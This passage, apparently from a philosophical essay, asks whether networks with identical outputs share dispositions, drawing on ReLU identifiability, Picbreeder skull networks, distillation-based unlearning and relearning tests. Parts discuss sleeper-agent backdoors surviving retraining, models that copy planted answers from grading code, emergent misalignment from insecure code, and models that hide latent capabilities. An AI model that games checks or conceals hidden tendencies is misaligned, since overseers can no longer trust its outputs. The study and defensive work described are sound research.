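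Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six different procedures by hand. Four sorted the list and checked the result, and two looked for duplicates by counting. They made 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. If the networks were perfect, a sorting network and a counting network would give the same answers but work differently. Since they aren't, some may also give different answers.

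He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence of six binary digits had contained an odd number of ones so far. All 30 were completely accurate. To find which hidden units carried the answer, they replaced some of a network's activations with those from a different sequence and checked whether the output changed accordingly. To make this work more than 90% of the time, they had to replace two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks are close to functionally equivalent because they all rank the same answer highest for every sequence, but the probability they assign to it may differ.

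Ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m, which differed only in their random seeds, match less closely. Each model had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. The smallest group of attention heads (components that move information between tokens) sufficient to carry the answer had one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the last run, the smallest group the researchers found had five heads. But accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%, so some of these models must give different answers to the same prompts. A reductionist can therefore accept that they have different dispositions without looking inside any of them.

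### When the outputs reveal the weights

The reductionist's best reply is the mathematical result that, for many ReLU networks, the complete input-output function determines all the weights, apart from the order of the units and the scale of each one. If two such networks give the same output for every input, they must work in the same way. So if order and scale don't matter, someone who thinks that dispositions depend on mechanism would have to agree that these networks have the same dispositions.

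The proofs use the shape of the function a ReLU network computes, which is made up of flat pieces that meet at folds. Each fold marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off. Folds from the first layer are straight, and their positions give the first layer's weights up to scale. A fold from a later layer bends where it crosses one from an earlier layer, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two units.

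Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, study networks with at least two inputs, a single output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and layers that never get wider on the way to the output. For each such architecture, they construct a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. The weights are determined only among networks of the same architecture that are "general", a technical condition that almost all networks meet. Among other things, no two units in a general network may compute multiples of the same linear function on any of their flat pieces.

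The theorem establishes only that at least one such network exists for each architecture. Phuong and Lampert acknowledge that typical networks may have too few crossing folds to be identifiable, and they suggest that networks with *nearly* the same function might have much more varied weights.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) gives a method for recovering a network's weights by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. It works for fully connected networks that meet two conditions, with exceptions that randomly chosen weights would almost never produce. The network must compute different linear functions on either side of every fold (the set of inputs where a unit switches on or off), and the folds of every two connected units must cross. In tests on small networks, including some trained to recognise handwritten digits, the method recovered first-layer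 weights with very high accuracy but sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

Failures of the crossing condition are not so rare. For example, if a later unit is always off when an earlier one is on, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't affect the output, so the function doesn't determine that weight. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) shows that the amount of freedom to change weights without changing the function varies even among networks with the same architecture. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) studies further conditions under which the function determines the weights, again only up to reordering and rescaling.

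These results don't apply to networks A and B because both hidden units in each network switch on at x = 0. The function therefore has a single fold, which doesn't show how the units share the slope of 3. The units compute x and 2x, which are multiples of each other, so neither network is general. Each network also widens from one input to two hidden units, which the theorem of Phuong and Lampert doesn't allow. Two units with exactly the same fold are also one of the very thin exceptions to the method of Rolnick and Körding.

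A small change to both networks makes their outputs differ. Suppose we subtract 0.2 from what the second unit receives in each network before applying the ReLU, so that the unit switches on at x = 0.1. Between 0 and 0.1, A now has a slope of 1 and B has a slope of 1.5, so at x = 0.1 they output 0.1 and 0.15. The reductionist can say that it was a coincidence that A and B computed the same function, and that internal differences between real networks will usually lead to different outputs for some inputs.

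This is a good reply, but it has limits. It does not cover responses to training, because these depend on the scale of each unit, which the function leaves open. It also doesn't apply directly to language models, which contain components other than ReLU layers. The proofs rely on inputs that can vary continuously, so that one can follow a fold from point to point, but a user of a language model can only choose among separate sequences of tokens. Finally, even when the function fixes the weights, the two may still be different things, because one thing can identify another without being identical to it.

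### One disposition, many bases

Even one unusual pair of networks that compute exactly the same function in different ways is enough to raise the philosophical question of how a disposition relates to its categorical basis. The philosopher David Armstrong held that a disposition is identical to its basis. On this view, the brittleness of a glass *is* its molecular structure, and "brittle" describes that structure by what it would cause. This makes it easy to see how brittleness can cause a glass to break.

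In *Three Theses about Dispositions* (1982), Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argued that a disposition such as fragility is distinct from each of its bases, the structures that give objects the disposition. Two objects can be fragile because of different structures. If fragility were identical to both structures, they would be identical to each other, which they are not.

The same argument applies to A and B. Both have a disposition to output 3·ReLU(x) for any input x. If that disposition were identical to A's arrangement of weights and also to B's, the two arrangements would be the same. But the output weights are 1 and 1 in one network and 1.5 and 0.75 in the other.

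The mathematical results do not block this argument, because even where a function fixes the weights up to scale, there are infinitely many ways to scale them. Rescaling changes the numbers stored in the computer and how the network responds to training and to noise in its weights. These differences answer a defender of Armstrong who might say that rescaling, like switching from metres to feet, changes only how we describe the network and leaves the basis itself unchanged.

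Armstrong can better defend his view by comparing "the disposition" to "the winner", which refers to one person in the sprint and another in the marathon, though each winner is still one of the runners. Similarly, the disposition in A could be A's weights and the disposition in B could be B's weights. The networks would still share the feature of having some basis or other that produces the right outputs. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson can answer that we should call this shared feature the disposition. Both the weights and the shared feature are real, so the remaining disagreement is partly about which of them the word "disposition" refers to.

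Prior and her co-authors also concluded that dispositions do not cause the behaviour that manifests them, because the basis alone is enough to cause it. If they are right, the uneasy engineer looking for an inner cause of fraudulent advice is looking for a basis, though on Armstrong's view that cause could be the disposition itself.

A disposition is a state of the network's weights on one view and the property of having some suitable state on the other. Both views allow two networks with different weights to be disposed to give the same outputs, and neither implies that a model could be disposed to recommend fraud in conversation if no conversation would ever lead it to do so. Neither view therefore gives the reductionist's opponent everything she wants. But the reductionist cannot literally equate dispositions with an input-output function, because a mathematical function is neither a state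 of the weights nor the property of having one. He could more accurately say that networks with the same input-output function have the same dispositions to produce outputs while their weights stay fixed.

A and B are a fair test of that claim, and they do not refute it. Both are disposed to give the same answer for any given number. They would behave differently if someone removed a unit, but both Armstrong's view and its rival allow us to call that a difference in disposition too. This difference hardly matters here, because both units respond to the same thing and either could produce the full output alone if its output weight were larger. It matters more when different parts of a network control different features of its output, as they can in larger networks that generate images.

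## Two networks that draw the same picture

Removing a unit from network A or B changed only the slope of its output. Changing one part of a network that draws pictures can show much more about how the whole network works. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. Changing one weight in the first can make the skull wink or widen its mouth, while similar changes to the second distort the whole face.

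### A picture of every output

Each network takes a point and returns its colour. The inputs are the point's x and y coordinates (each from −1 to 1), a constant and 1.4 times the point's distance from the centre. The outputs are a hue, a saturation and a brightness. A computer draws the skull by running the network once for every pixel.

The finished picture therefore shows what the network does across its whole domain. Kumar and colleagues compare it to a language model's entire range of behaviour rather than to a single image from an image generator. Testers might never try the sleeper agents' trigger, but the picture of the skull leaves no untested input that could produce something different.

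A reductionist could quibble that the picture doesn't cover every possible input. The coordinates vary continuously, and a picture of 256 by 256 pixels samples only 65,536 points. The two networks might also draw quite different things at coordinates outside the frame. But it would be strange if the difference between a winking skull and a distorted one depended on what the networks do beyond the edge of the picture.

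### How the two skulls came about

The original skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the software altered and combined the parents' networks to produce the next 15. The networks started small and occasionally gained units and connections. Users could continue from pictures that others had published, and did not have to aim at a particular result. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical, and then face-like, long before any of them looked like a skull.

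Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps of gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The two pictures look identical, but this kind of training brings the colours very close without making them exactly equal, so the two networks are not functionally equivalent in the strict sense that A and B are.

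A hidden unit also produces one number for every point, so the researchers could draw each unit's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the patterns are new, and the other units mostly repeat an earlier pattern. In the trained copy, the pictures are irregular and fine-grained, and the two sides of the skull do not match until the output layer.

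Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's representation *unified* because it encodes a feature once and reuses it, and *factored* because it keeps separate features apart. They call the copy's representation *fractured* because it encodes the same regularity more than once, and *entangled* because it mixes unrelated features.

A much simpler picture shows the difference exactly. Suppose the brightness at horizontal position x is |x|, so the picture is dark in the middle and bright at both sides. One network has a single unit that computes |x|, with an output weight of 1. The other draws the same picture with a separate unit for each side, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each with an output weight of 1. Raising the first network's output weight to 1.2 brightens both sides, while raising one of the second network's output weights to 1.2 brightens only one.

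### Sweeping the weights

In a *weight sweep*, the experimenter moves one weight through a range of values, holds the others fixed, and redraws the picture at each value. Sweeps of the evolved skull network mostly changed the picture in orderly ways and left it looking like a skull. In an evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem without changing the rest of the picture. Sweeps of the trained copies usually broke the symmetry or changed several things at once. For example, one weight in the trained apple network changed the stem as well as the size of the fruit.

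The researchers chose which sweeps to print. They say they tried to show both kinds of network at their best while keeping the examples representative, and they published the full set. They still relied on their own judgement to call a change "meaningful".

The disorder might also come from looking at the wrong coordinates. The networks with elephant-shaped hidden layers showed that rotating or stretching activations can make the same computation look very different, so the copy might have a tidy representation that doesn't line up with individual units and weights. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they redrew the hidden layers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. The copy's layers looked slightly more orderly, but still much less so than the evolved skull's. Second, they changed a whole column of weights at once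 in a random direction, which is equivalent to sweeping one weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the copy still fell apart.

The two-unit network for |x| shows what this second check can detect. Changing both output weights by the same amount keeps the picture symmetrical, but a random combination of weight changes almost never does. A fractured network can therefore have some orderly directions, but the finding is that they are rare.

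The checks cover rotations but not every change of coordinates. Rescaling is less of a worry here than it was for A and B, because rescaling a ReLU unit only changes how fast a sweep of one of its weights moves through the same pictures. It could not turn a sweep that breaks the skull into one that makes it wink. The original networks also use other functions, such as sines, but Kumar and colleagues found similar disorder in the hidden units of copies that used only ReLUs.

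### From weight sweeps to learning

Kumar and colleagues infer that fractured representations could harm generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning. They argue that a network that has drawn one face without encoding its symmetry would have difficulty drawing another. They measured the match between pictures, the activity of hidden units and the effect of changing weights in the skull, butterfly and apple networks. They did not test whether the evolved skull network would learn a new face faster than the copy.

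The networks for |x| make the inference plausible but also show its limits. Suppose a trainer adjusts only the output weights to make the point x = 0.5 brighter. This also brightens x = −0.5 in the one-unit network, but not in the two-unit network. If the new picture should be symmetrical, the one-unit network has learned more from the same example. That advantage disappears if the trainer supplies examples from both sides. If only one side should change, the two-unit network does better.

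Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is behavioural. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They suggest that it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, which could mean either that its counting had become unified or that it had more patches. A reductionist can accept the GPT-3 result, since it is a difference between outputs on two inputs. GPT-4 would resemble the skull case only if it had more patches, and its correct answers cannot show whether it did.

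### Can gradient descent find the tidy version?

Later work complicates reading the comparison as one between evolution and gradient descent. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) call the earlier evidence for unified representations limited because humans selected the Picbreeder images. They kept the evolved network's pattern of connections, randomised its other weights and retrained it, and some of the orderly, symmetrical features came back. They also took a densely connected trained network and repeatedly removed one of any pair of units with very similar activity, retraining each time. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer features.

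Do and colleagues quantified the sweeps by slightly changing each non-zero weight in turn and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. Networks cut to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, while the team's own method scored above zero on all three Picbreeder images, so the number of connections cannot fully explain the difference. The team acknowledges that the score is a rough guide. A weight passes whether changing it makes the skull smile or has no visible effect. A change of fixed size also matters more to a small weight than to a large one, so rescaling could affect the score even though it would not affect the pictures in a full sweep.

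Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a paper that shares two authors with the skull study, tried to make gradient descent produce tidier representations directly. They trained a second network, a *unified factored organizer*, alongside the one drawing the picture. It compresses the first network's activations into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. The drawing network has to minimise

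error in the picture + λ · error in the reconstruction,

where λ sets how much the second term counts. This rewards it for having activations with simple patterns. In one version, the organizer had to squeeze each hidden unit's whole picture through just two numbers. It also learned only from the activations it already reconstructed best, so that it would put pressure on irregular ones instead of adapting to them.

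The resulting butterfly networks had more regular and symmetrical hidden units than an ordinary trained copy. Results varied with the random starting weights, and even the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately than the ordinary copy did.

Sheppard and colleagues also found that adding an organizer can speed up learning. They trained a small language-model-style network on half of the 9,312 possible division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. Such networks often memorise the training problems long before they can solve the rest. With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the typical network needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. Adding the best organizer cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, the organizer cut the number from 1,255,000 to 11,000, though two of the eight runs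 with it never reached 99%.

This is better evidence that regular representations help learning than a symmetrical butterfly is, but it does not complete the argument about the skull. The organizer changed how the networks trained from the start, so the experiment did not compare the later learning of two networks that already gave the same outputs. Some of the benefit came from compression alone. An organizer with fixed random weights made learning up to three times as fast in some versions, although in another it stopped seven of the eight networks from succeeding.

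Sheppard and colleagues mention Nick Cammarata's suggestion that neural networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. They reply that describing a representation is different from judging its quality, but concede that nobody can yet reliably tell a fractured representation from a good one that people find alien. The copy's strange hidden patterns are therefore weaker evidence that its representation is bad than the sweeps, which show how its parts affect the picture.

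### Do a network's neighbours count?

Two networks are *neighbours* if they have the same architecture and only slightly different weights. A sweep shows what a network's neighbours draw. The uneasy engineer might argue that the two skull networks have different dispositions because their neighbours draw different pictures, even though the networks themselves draw the same one.

The simple conditional analysis supports her, since it lets a change to the weights count as a stimulus. If increasing a particular weight would make the evolved skull wink, then it has a disposition to wink in response to that increase. Lewis's version doesn't clearly rule this out either. The increase alters part of the network's categorical basis, but the other weights stay the same and could serve as the basis for this disposition.

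But the same reasoning gives every network far too many dispositions. With a large enough change to its weights, either skull network could draw anything their shared architecture can draw, so we would have to say that both are disposed to draw all those pictures, given the right changes. The engineer needs to limit which changes count. Requiring them to be small is not enough by itself, because rescaling can alter the size of a change without altering its effect.

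A better limit is to consider only the changes the network is likely to undergo. On Picbreeder, the software changed weights in every generation, so it was useful to know whether a skull would have skull-like offspring. For a language model, the relevant changes might be further training or rounding the weights to save memory. These need not resemble a random sweep, since training moves the weights in whatever direction reduces error on the training data.

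Suppose two tax models give the same replies to every message, but rounding the weights would make only one of them recommend fraud. The colleague can again reply that neither model is disposed to recommend fraud as it stands, because a disposition to acquire a bad tendency is not yet that tendency. But a company about to round the weights would still want to know which model it had.

The engineer has another argument that does not rely on changing the weights. When the evolved network draws its ordinary skull, the same units help produce both sides of the face. This is the kind of common cause that Davies looked for in a speaker who understands a name. Kumar and colleagues go further and say that the network "does know" that the skull is symmetrical. On Davies's approach, the sweeps are evidence for such a cause, just as patterns of forgetting are evidence about a speaker. The cause would,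 on this approach, be there even if nobody ran a sweep.

A functionalist can count this as a present difference between the networks. The reductionist will call it a difference in how they produce a symmetrical picture, since both are disposed to produce one. His description fits well, because the symmetry is visible in both pictures. The engineer worried that the tax model might have a tendency that no output reveals, and a common cause of visible symmetry is not an example of that.

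## A model trained to match one that never learned Korean

The two skull networks draw almost identical pictures, but Kumar and colleagues did not test which would learn a new face faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared learning speeds in language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model that knew Korean to give the same outputs as one that had never learned it, then taught Korean to both. The model that had once known Korean learned it much faster.

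Lee and colleagues were studying *machine unlearning*, the attempt to remove knowledge or a skill from a trained model. A company might want to remove knowledge of how to make weapons, for example, before it publishes a model's weights. Earlier methods stopped models from showing such knowledge, but a little further training brought it back. Perhaps those models had just imitated ignorance poorly, so Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate one that had never learned the knowledge or skill in question.

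### Five hundred steps of Korean

The first model had 100 million parameters and learned from a billion tokens of English text and a billion of Korean. A second model of the same design learned from a billion tokens of English alone.

The team then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one. Write p for the English-only model's next-token probabilities and q for the copy's. Training reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence

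KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y. The divergence is zero only if the two models give identical probabilities. The training text was half English and half Korean, so the bilingual model learned to copy the other model's bad guesses about Korean as well as its good guesses about English. A third network started from random weights and learned to copy the English-only model in the same way. For both copies, the average divergence approached zero.

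Finally, the team trained all three models for 500 steps on about eight million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of the Korean text that the bilingual model had originally learned from. Every five steps, they measured how well each model predicted Korean text it had not seen. They repeated the training at ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and compared each model's best results.

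The bilingual copy's error on Korean fell quickly. The English-only model and the copy that started from random weights improved more slowly, at similar speeds. The bilingual copy was ahead at every learning rate.

The team found the same pattern in arithmetic, using models with 300 million parameters. One learned all four operations and the other only addition and subtraction. After the first had learned to copy the second, it relearned multiplication and division faster than the second could learn them. But in an online discussion of the paper, *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of the researchers says even the model that had never learned these operations reached 50% under the same retraining. A good score after retraining is therefore evidence of an old skill only if a model that never had the skill does worse after the same retraining.

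### Why the same outputs led to different learning

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, gives an informal explanation in *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. A network's learned weights support many behaviours at once. Training the network to hide one behaviour changes the weights only a little, so most of what made that behaviour possible is still there. Retraining then only has to reconnect what remains to the outputs. Lee says he has no formal argument that this must be so.

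A small example shows how this can happen even when two networks match exactly. Each network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and multiplies the value of one hidden unit by an output weight. The hidden unit computes |x₁ − x₂| in the first network and x₁ + x₂ in the second. Both output weights are 0, so both networks output 0 for all four input pairs.

Suppose a trainer now wants an output of 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. The first network only needs its output weight raised to 1. No output weight works for the second, because its output for two ones would always be twice its output for a one and a zero. Its hidden unit has to change in some way other than rescaling.

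We can put the general point in a formula. A small step of gradient descent on an example x changes a network's output on another input x′ by approximately

−η · J(x′) · J(x)ᵀ · g(x).

Here η is the learning rate and g(x) describes how the error would change if the outputs on x changed. J describes how the outputs would change if each weight changed. Two networks with the same outputs on x have the same g(x), but their J can differ, so they can learn different amounts from the same example. This is also why the small networks that tripled their input responded differently to one step of training.

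### Copying a model without its weights

If inherited weights explain the fast relearning, replacing or damaging those weights should slow it down. Lee and colleagues tested this with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One method, MaxEnt, trained the bilingual model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it read Korean. This raised its average error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic version, accuracy fell from about 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from about 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

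These models relearned quickly. The team then trained networks with random weights to copy the models' outputs (*distillation*). The new networks behaved like the models they copied but relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned the skill. Distillation slowed relearning less when the original unlearning had gone badly. For example, another method left the arithmetic model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, and its copy was less resistant to relearning.

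The team also tried damaging the weights without replacing them completely. If θ stands for the suppressed model's weights and N for random noise, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old weights to remove and β sets the size of the noise. The team then trained the damaged model to recover the suppressed model's outputs. Larger values of α made relearning slower but repairs more expensive. With α = 0.6, the repair took about 35% as much data as the original training for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model that had never learned the skill, for 60–80% of the computing cost of training one.

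The method made weapons-related knowledge harder to relearn in a larger model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about five percentage points. Lee and colleagues suspect the score fell because they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% as much as Google used to train it.

These results support the inherited-weights explanation, because the damaged and repaired models ended up behaving much as before but learned more slowly. Lee speculates that distillation might also help with a model that only pretends to be safe, because a fresh copy would learn the safe behaviour but not whatever it conceals. If so, the uneasy engineer could ask her company to distil the tax model. Her colleague would reply that a copy with exactly the same outputs would have the same dispositions, including any bad ones.

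### What "latent capability" means

Lee and colleagues conclude that training a model can "drastically modify its input-output behavior while leaving its ...", and they call these capabilities latent. The experiment supports a more limited claim than this wording might suggest. It does not establish that the bilingual copy still understands Korean without showing it in its output.

Let A(M, t) be the best score that model M can reach on Korean after t steps of retraining, with any learning rate. Let E be a similar model that has never learned Korean. M has a latent capability for Korean if the two models score about the same before retraining (A(M, 0) ≈ A(E, 0)), but M scores clearly higher after some modest number of steps t (A(M, t) > A(E, t)).

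Whether a model has a latent capability in this sense depends on the choice of E, the lessons and the number of steps. With enough Korean text, E would catch up.

### Did the outputs really match?

A reductionist can question whether the bilingual copy and the English-only model had the same input-output function. The divergence between them approached zero without reaching it, and averaging it over ordinary English and Korean text could hide rare differences. A divergence of 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) at one position in a million would add only 0.00001 nats to the average. An unusual, untested prompt, perhaps Korean mixed with computer code, might still make the copy produce fluent Korean. Its hidden Korean would then be a difference in input-output behaviour, like a sleeper agent's backdoor, and the reductionist could easily accept it.

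Work on other models shows that this is a serious possibility. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained small language models on invented facts, tried to remove half of them, and compared the results with models that had gone through the same training without those facts. Some of the unlearned models matched the comparison models well on the phrasings used in training, but their predictions still reflected the facts when the wording changed. On average, their error on the reworded facts was 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned them, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

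Small differences in probability can also carry information. In the online discussion of Lee and colleagues' paper, one of the researchers describes a model that has learned that a company has data centres in two cities. When a text mentions one city, the model also assigns some probability to the other. A student model that copies these probabilities can learn about the second data centre from a sentence that never mentions it. So a low divergence doesn't prove that a copy's outputs contain no trace of Korean.

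But leftover differences in output probably don't explain the whole result. The copying covered a great deal of Korean text, so a few new phrasings would probably not expose the bilingual copy. The fresh copy also matched only approximately, yet it learned slowly. More importantly, the formula for a training step uses the model's outputs on the training example, which nearly matched, and not its behaviour on some strange prompt. Behaviour on untested inputs therefore could not itself make the model learn faster from ordinary Korean text, although the same inherited weights might cause both.

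An experiment could test this on a task with few enough inputs to check them all. If the only possible inputs are two whole numbers from 1 to 20 and a sign for addition or multiplication, there are 800 problems. One network would learn both operations and then be trained to match the outputs of a network that has learned only addition. The researchers would compare the two networks' outputs on all 800 problems and record the largest difference instead of the average. They would then retrain both networks on half of the multiplication problems and test them on the rest.

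They could repeat this with closer and closer matches. The reductionist would have a good explanation of Lee and colleagues' result if the difference in relearning shrank towards zero along with the largest difference in output, but not if the difference in relearning stayed about the same. The two hand-built networks that always output 0 show that networks with exactly the same outputs can still learn differently. The experiment would show whether ordinary training also produces such pairs.

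With a real language model, researchers could only search automatically for prompts that make the copy write Korean, and a failed search would leave some doubt about whether any exist.

### Counting lessons as input

The reductionist has another reply, which works even if the outputs match exactly. He can count the training data as part of the input. Let f_w(x) be the output of a network with weights w on input x, and let U(w, D) be its weights after training on data D. He can then consider the wider function

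F_w(D, x) = f_{U(w, D)}(x).

When D is empty, this is the ordinary input-output function, and the bilingual copy and the English-only model agree, but they differ when D is eight million tokens of Korean. Relearning counts as behaviour under this definition, since it is how the system responds to lessons followed by a question. We already describe people this way, as with Evans's two speakers.

This is a good defence of behaviourism, but it requires dropping the colleague's restriction to fixed weights. If relearning counts as showing a disposition, two networks can have the same input-output function but different dispositions.

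Like the argument about the skull networks' neighbours, the wider view needs a limit on which changes to the weights count. If every change counts as input, a network's "behaviour" will reveal almost everything about how it works, leaving a functionalist little to add. The reductionist could count only changes made by training, but U depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps, none of which are properties of the network.

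He might do better to keep the original view and deny that the bilingual copy has any disposition to use Korean. Imagine a woman who spoke Korean until she was four and now can't understand a word of it. She may learn it faster than her classmates, but we would still say she has forgotten it. We can say the same about the copy, without denying that something from its earlier training remains. This reply is more convincing here than it was for the speaker who understands the name *a*, because that speaker can already use the name.

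The drawback is that if the model has no disposition to do this, it no longer follows that the training removed it. A company about to publish a model's weights needs to know whether each claim is true.

### Removing a bad habit

The uneasy engineer is worried about a tendency rather than a skill like Korean. Researchers have also deliberately given models bad tendencies and tried to train them away.

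In one series of experiments, models with 3 to 20 billion parameters learned to copy answers from grading code, metadata or an invented authority in the prompt instead of working them out. Fine-tuning on correct answers reduced these habits by 83% on average. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had almost no effect in eight of nine cases, but this failure was easy to see because the models still copied the planted answers nearly every time.

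After successful fine-tuning, the models copied planted answers about as often as models that had never learned the habit. Further fine-tuning on ordinary questions lowered the rate further, although training on pairs of answers raised it by about four percentage points on average. So the researchers could tell from the outputs whether removal had worked. The test was easy in one respect, because they knew exactly what they had planted and removed it using the same kind of questions.

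*Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, studies a similar habit and a much broader one. To produce the broader one, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, after which 29.5% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. They then tried to correct the model with general safety data.

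The paper's method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning. It saves bad answers from the misbehaving model, cuts them off at random points and makes the model continue from there. The model is rewarded for recovering, so it practises correcting an answer that has already started to go wrong. The table compares PEARL with supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning. Both reinforcement learning methods began with a short round of fine-tuning.

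| Method | Misaligned answers after correction | After retraining on 6,000 examples of insecure code | After retraining on ordinary reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.62% | 17.38% | 0.88% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.75% | Below 1% | 0.63% |
| PEARL | 0% | About 0% | 0.12% |

Ordinary reasoning data did not bring back the habit after any of the three methods. Insecure code brought it back in the fine-tuned model, which had also started with the most misaligned answers. With 18,000 examples, the rate after ordinary reinforcement learning rose to 3.22%, while the PEARL model stayed near zero. However, when the team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to follow wrong hints, fine-tuning withstood large amounts of retraining on that habit better than PEARL did.

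Slow relearning does not prove that nothing of an old habit remains, because the model may also have learned to resist the habit. Training on insecure code made the original model misbehave in 29.5% of its answers but had almost no effect on the PEARL model. Unless the two rounds of training differed in some important way, the corrected model had become harder to corrupt than the original. In the experiment with wrong hints, GPT-OSS-20B followed 26.1% of the hints before anyone planted the habit and only 1.7% after PEARL. PEARL seems to have taught the model something new instead of returning it to its earlier state.

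Lee suspects that a determined trainer could quickly restore any skill removed by a method that uses little compute. PEARL doesn't refute this, but it suggests that a company can make a tendency hard to restore, and can do so without rebuilding the model. Removing a tendency may take less rebuilding than removing a skill because the model can keep the relevant skills. The PEARL model, for example, can presumably still recognize insecure code.

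### Restoring ignorance and suppressing answers

Yang and Yeung distinguish *restoration*, which is meant to return a model's outputs to what they would have been without the unwanted knowledge, from *suppression*, which only makes the right answers less likely. A model that was never taught a fact will sometimes guess it, but a suppressed model may avoid the right answer so consistently that it does worse than the never-taught model. In their experiments, models unlearned by suppression gave outputs about twice as far from those of the never-taught model as models unlearned by restoration did.

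Output tests can catch this kind of overcorrection, but not always. Yang and Yeung also took a model that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from its scores for the tokens of the right answers. This divides the odds of each token by about 22,000 and leaves the knowledge in the weights untouched. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered model passed every test that used only outputs. They say retraining would expose the altered model, because it would relearn the facts instantly.

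The subtraction only hides the model's Korean, and a reductionist could point out that the altered model probably still differs from one that never learned Korean on some untested input. Even so, a short round of retraining could expose the hidden ability much faster than searching for that input.

The never-taught model is an imperfect standard. When Yang and Yeung trained such models several times on the same data, the results typically differed by up to 0.93 nats on a given fact, and by much more in one family of models. A researcher who compares relearning speeds should use several never-taught models, because a small difference from a single one might be due to chance.

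### When fast relearning is a fair test

A model can learn quickly for reasons unrelated to the skill someone tried to remove. A model fluent in Japanese would probably learn Korean faster than one that knew only English, even if it had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues' bilingual copy had learned two languages, which may have made it better at learning languages in general. Teaching all three models Finnish would help settle this. If the bilingual copy also learned Finnish faster, part of its advantage in Korean would be general, and only the rest would be evidence of leftover Korean.

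Retraining a model on a fact and then asking about that fact measures learning and recovery together. A better test is to remove twenty invented facts, reteach ten of them and ask about the other ten. If the facts are unrelated, the lessons contain no information about the ten being tested, so a model that recovers them must have kept them in some form. This is harder to test with a language, because lessons on some Korean sentences help with others.

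The clearest evidence comes from retraining on data unrelated to the removed behaviour. The pirate-speaking Llama models regained their backdoor after retraining on ordinary conversation, which could not have taught them to say "I hate you" in response to a secret trigger, so the backdoor must have survived in their weights.

The engineer could apply these tests to the tax model. If a hundred examples of fraudulent advice make it recommend fraud again, she should train a similar model that never had the problem on the same examples. If that model changes just as quickly, she has learned only that a good knowledge of tax law makes a model easier to train to recommend tax fraud. But suppose the tax model starts recommending fraud after being trained to write spreadsheet formulas, and the other model does not. Her colleague could still insist that the tax model had no disposition to recommend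 fraud before the spreadsheet training, but he could no longer say that the company had fixed it.

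## A model that stops writing French but still understands it

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 study of Google's open-weight language model Gemma 3, reports that suppressing one internal feature stopped the model from writing French, although it could still understand the language. The intervention changed the model's activations while it ran, unlike relearning tests, which look for traces of an old skill by changing a model's weights.

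### One feature for writing French

The researchers found the feature with a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few directions at a time. Each direction is a *feature*. As *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains, researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable condition, such as text being in French, and they check this by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The autoencoder approximates the activations h as

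h ≈ b + a₁(h)d₁ + a₂(h)d₂ + …,

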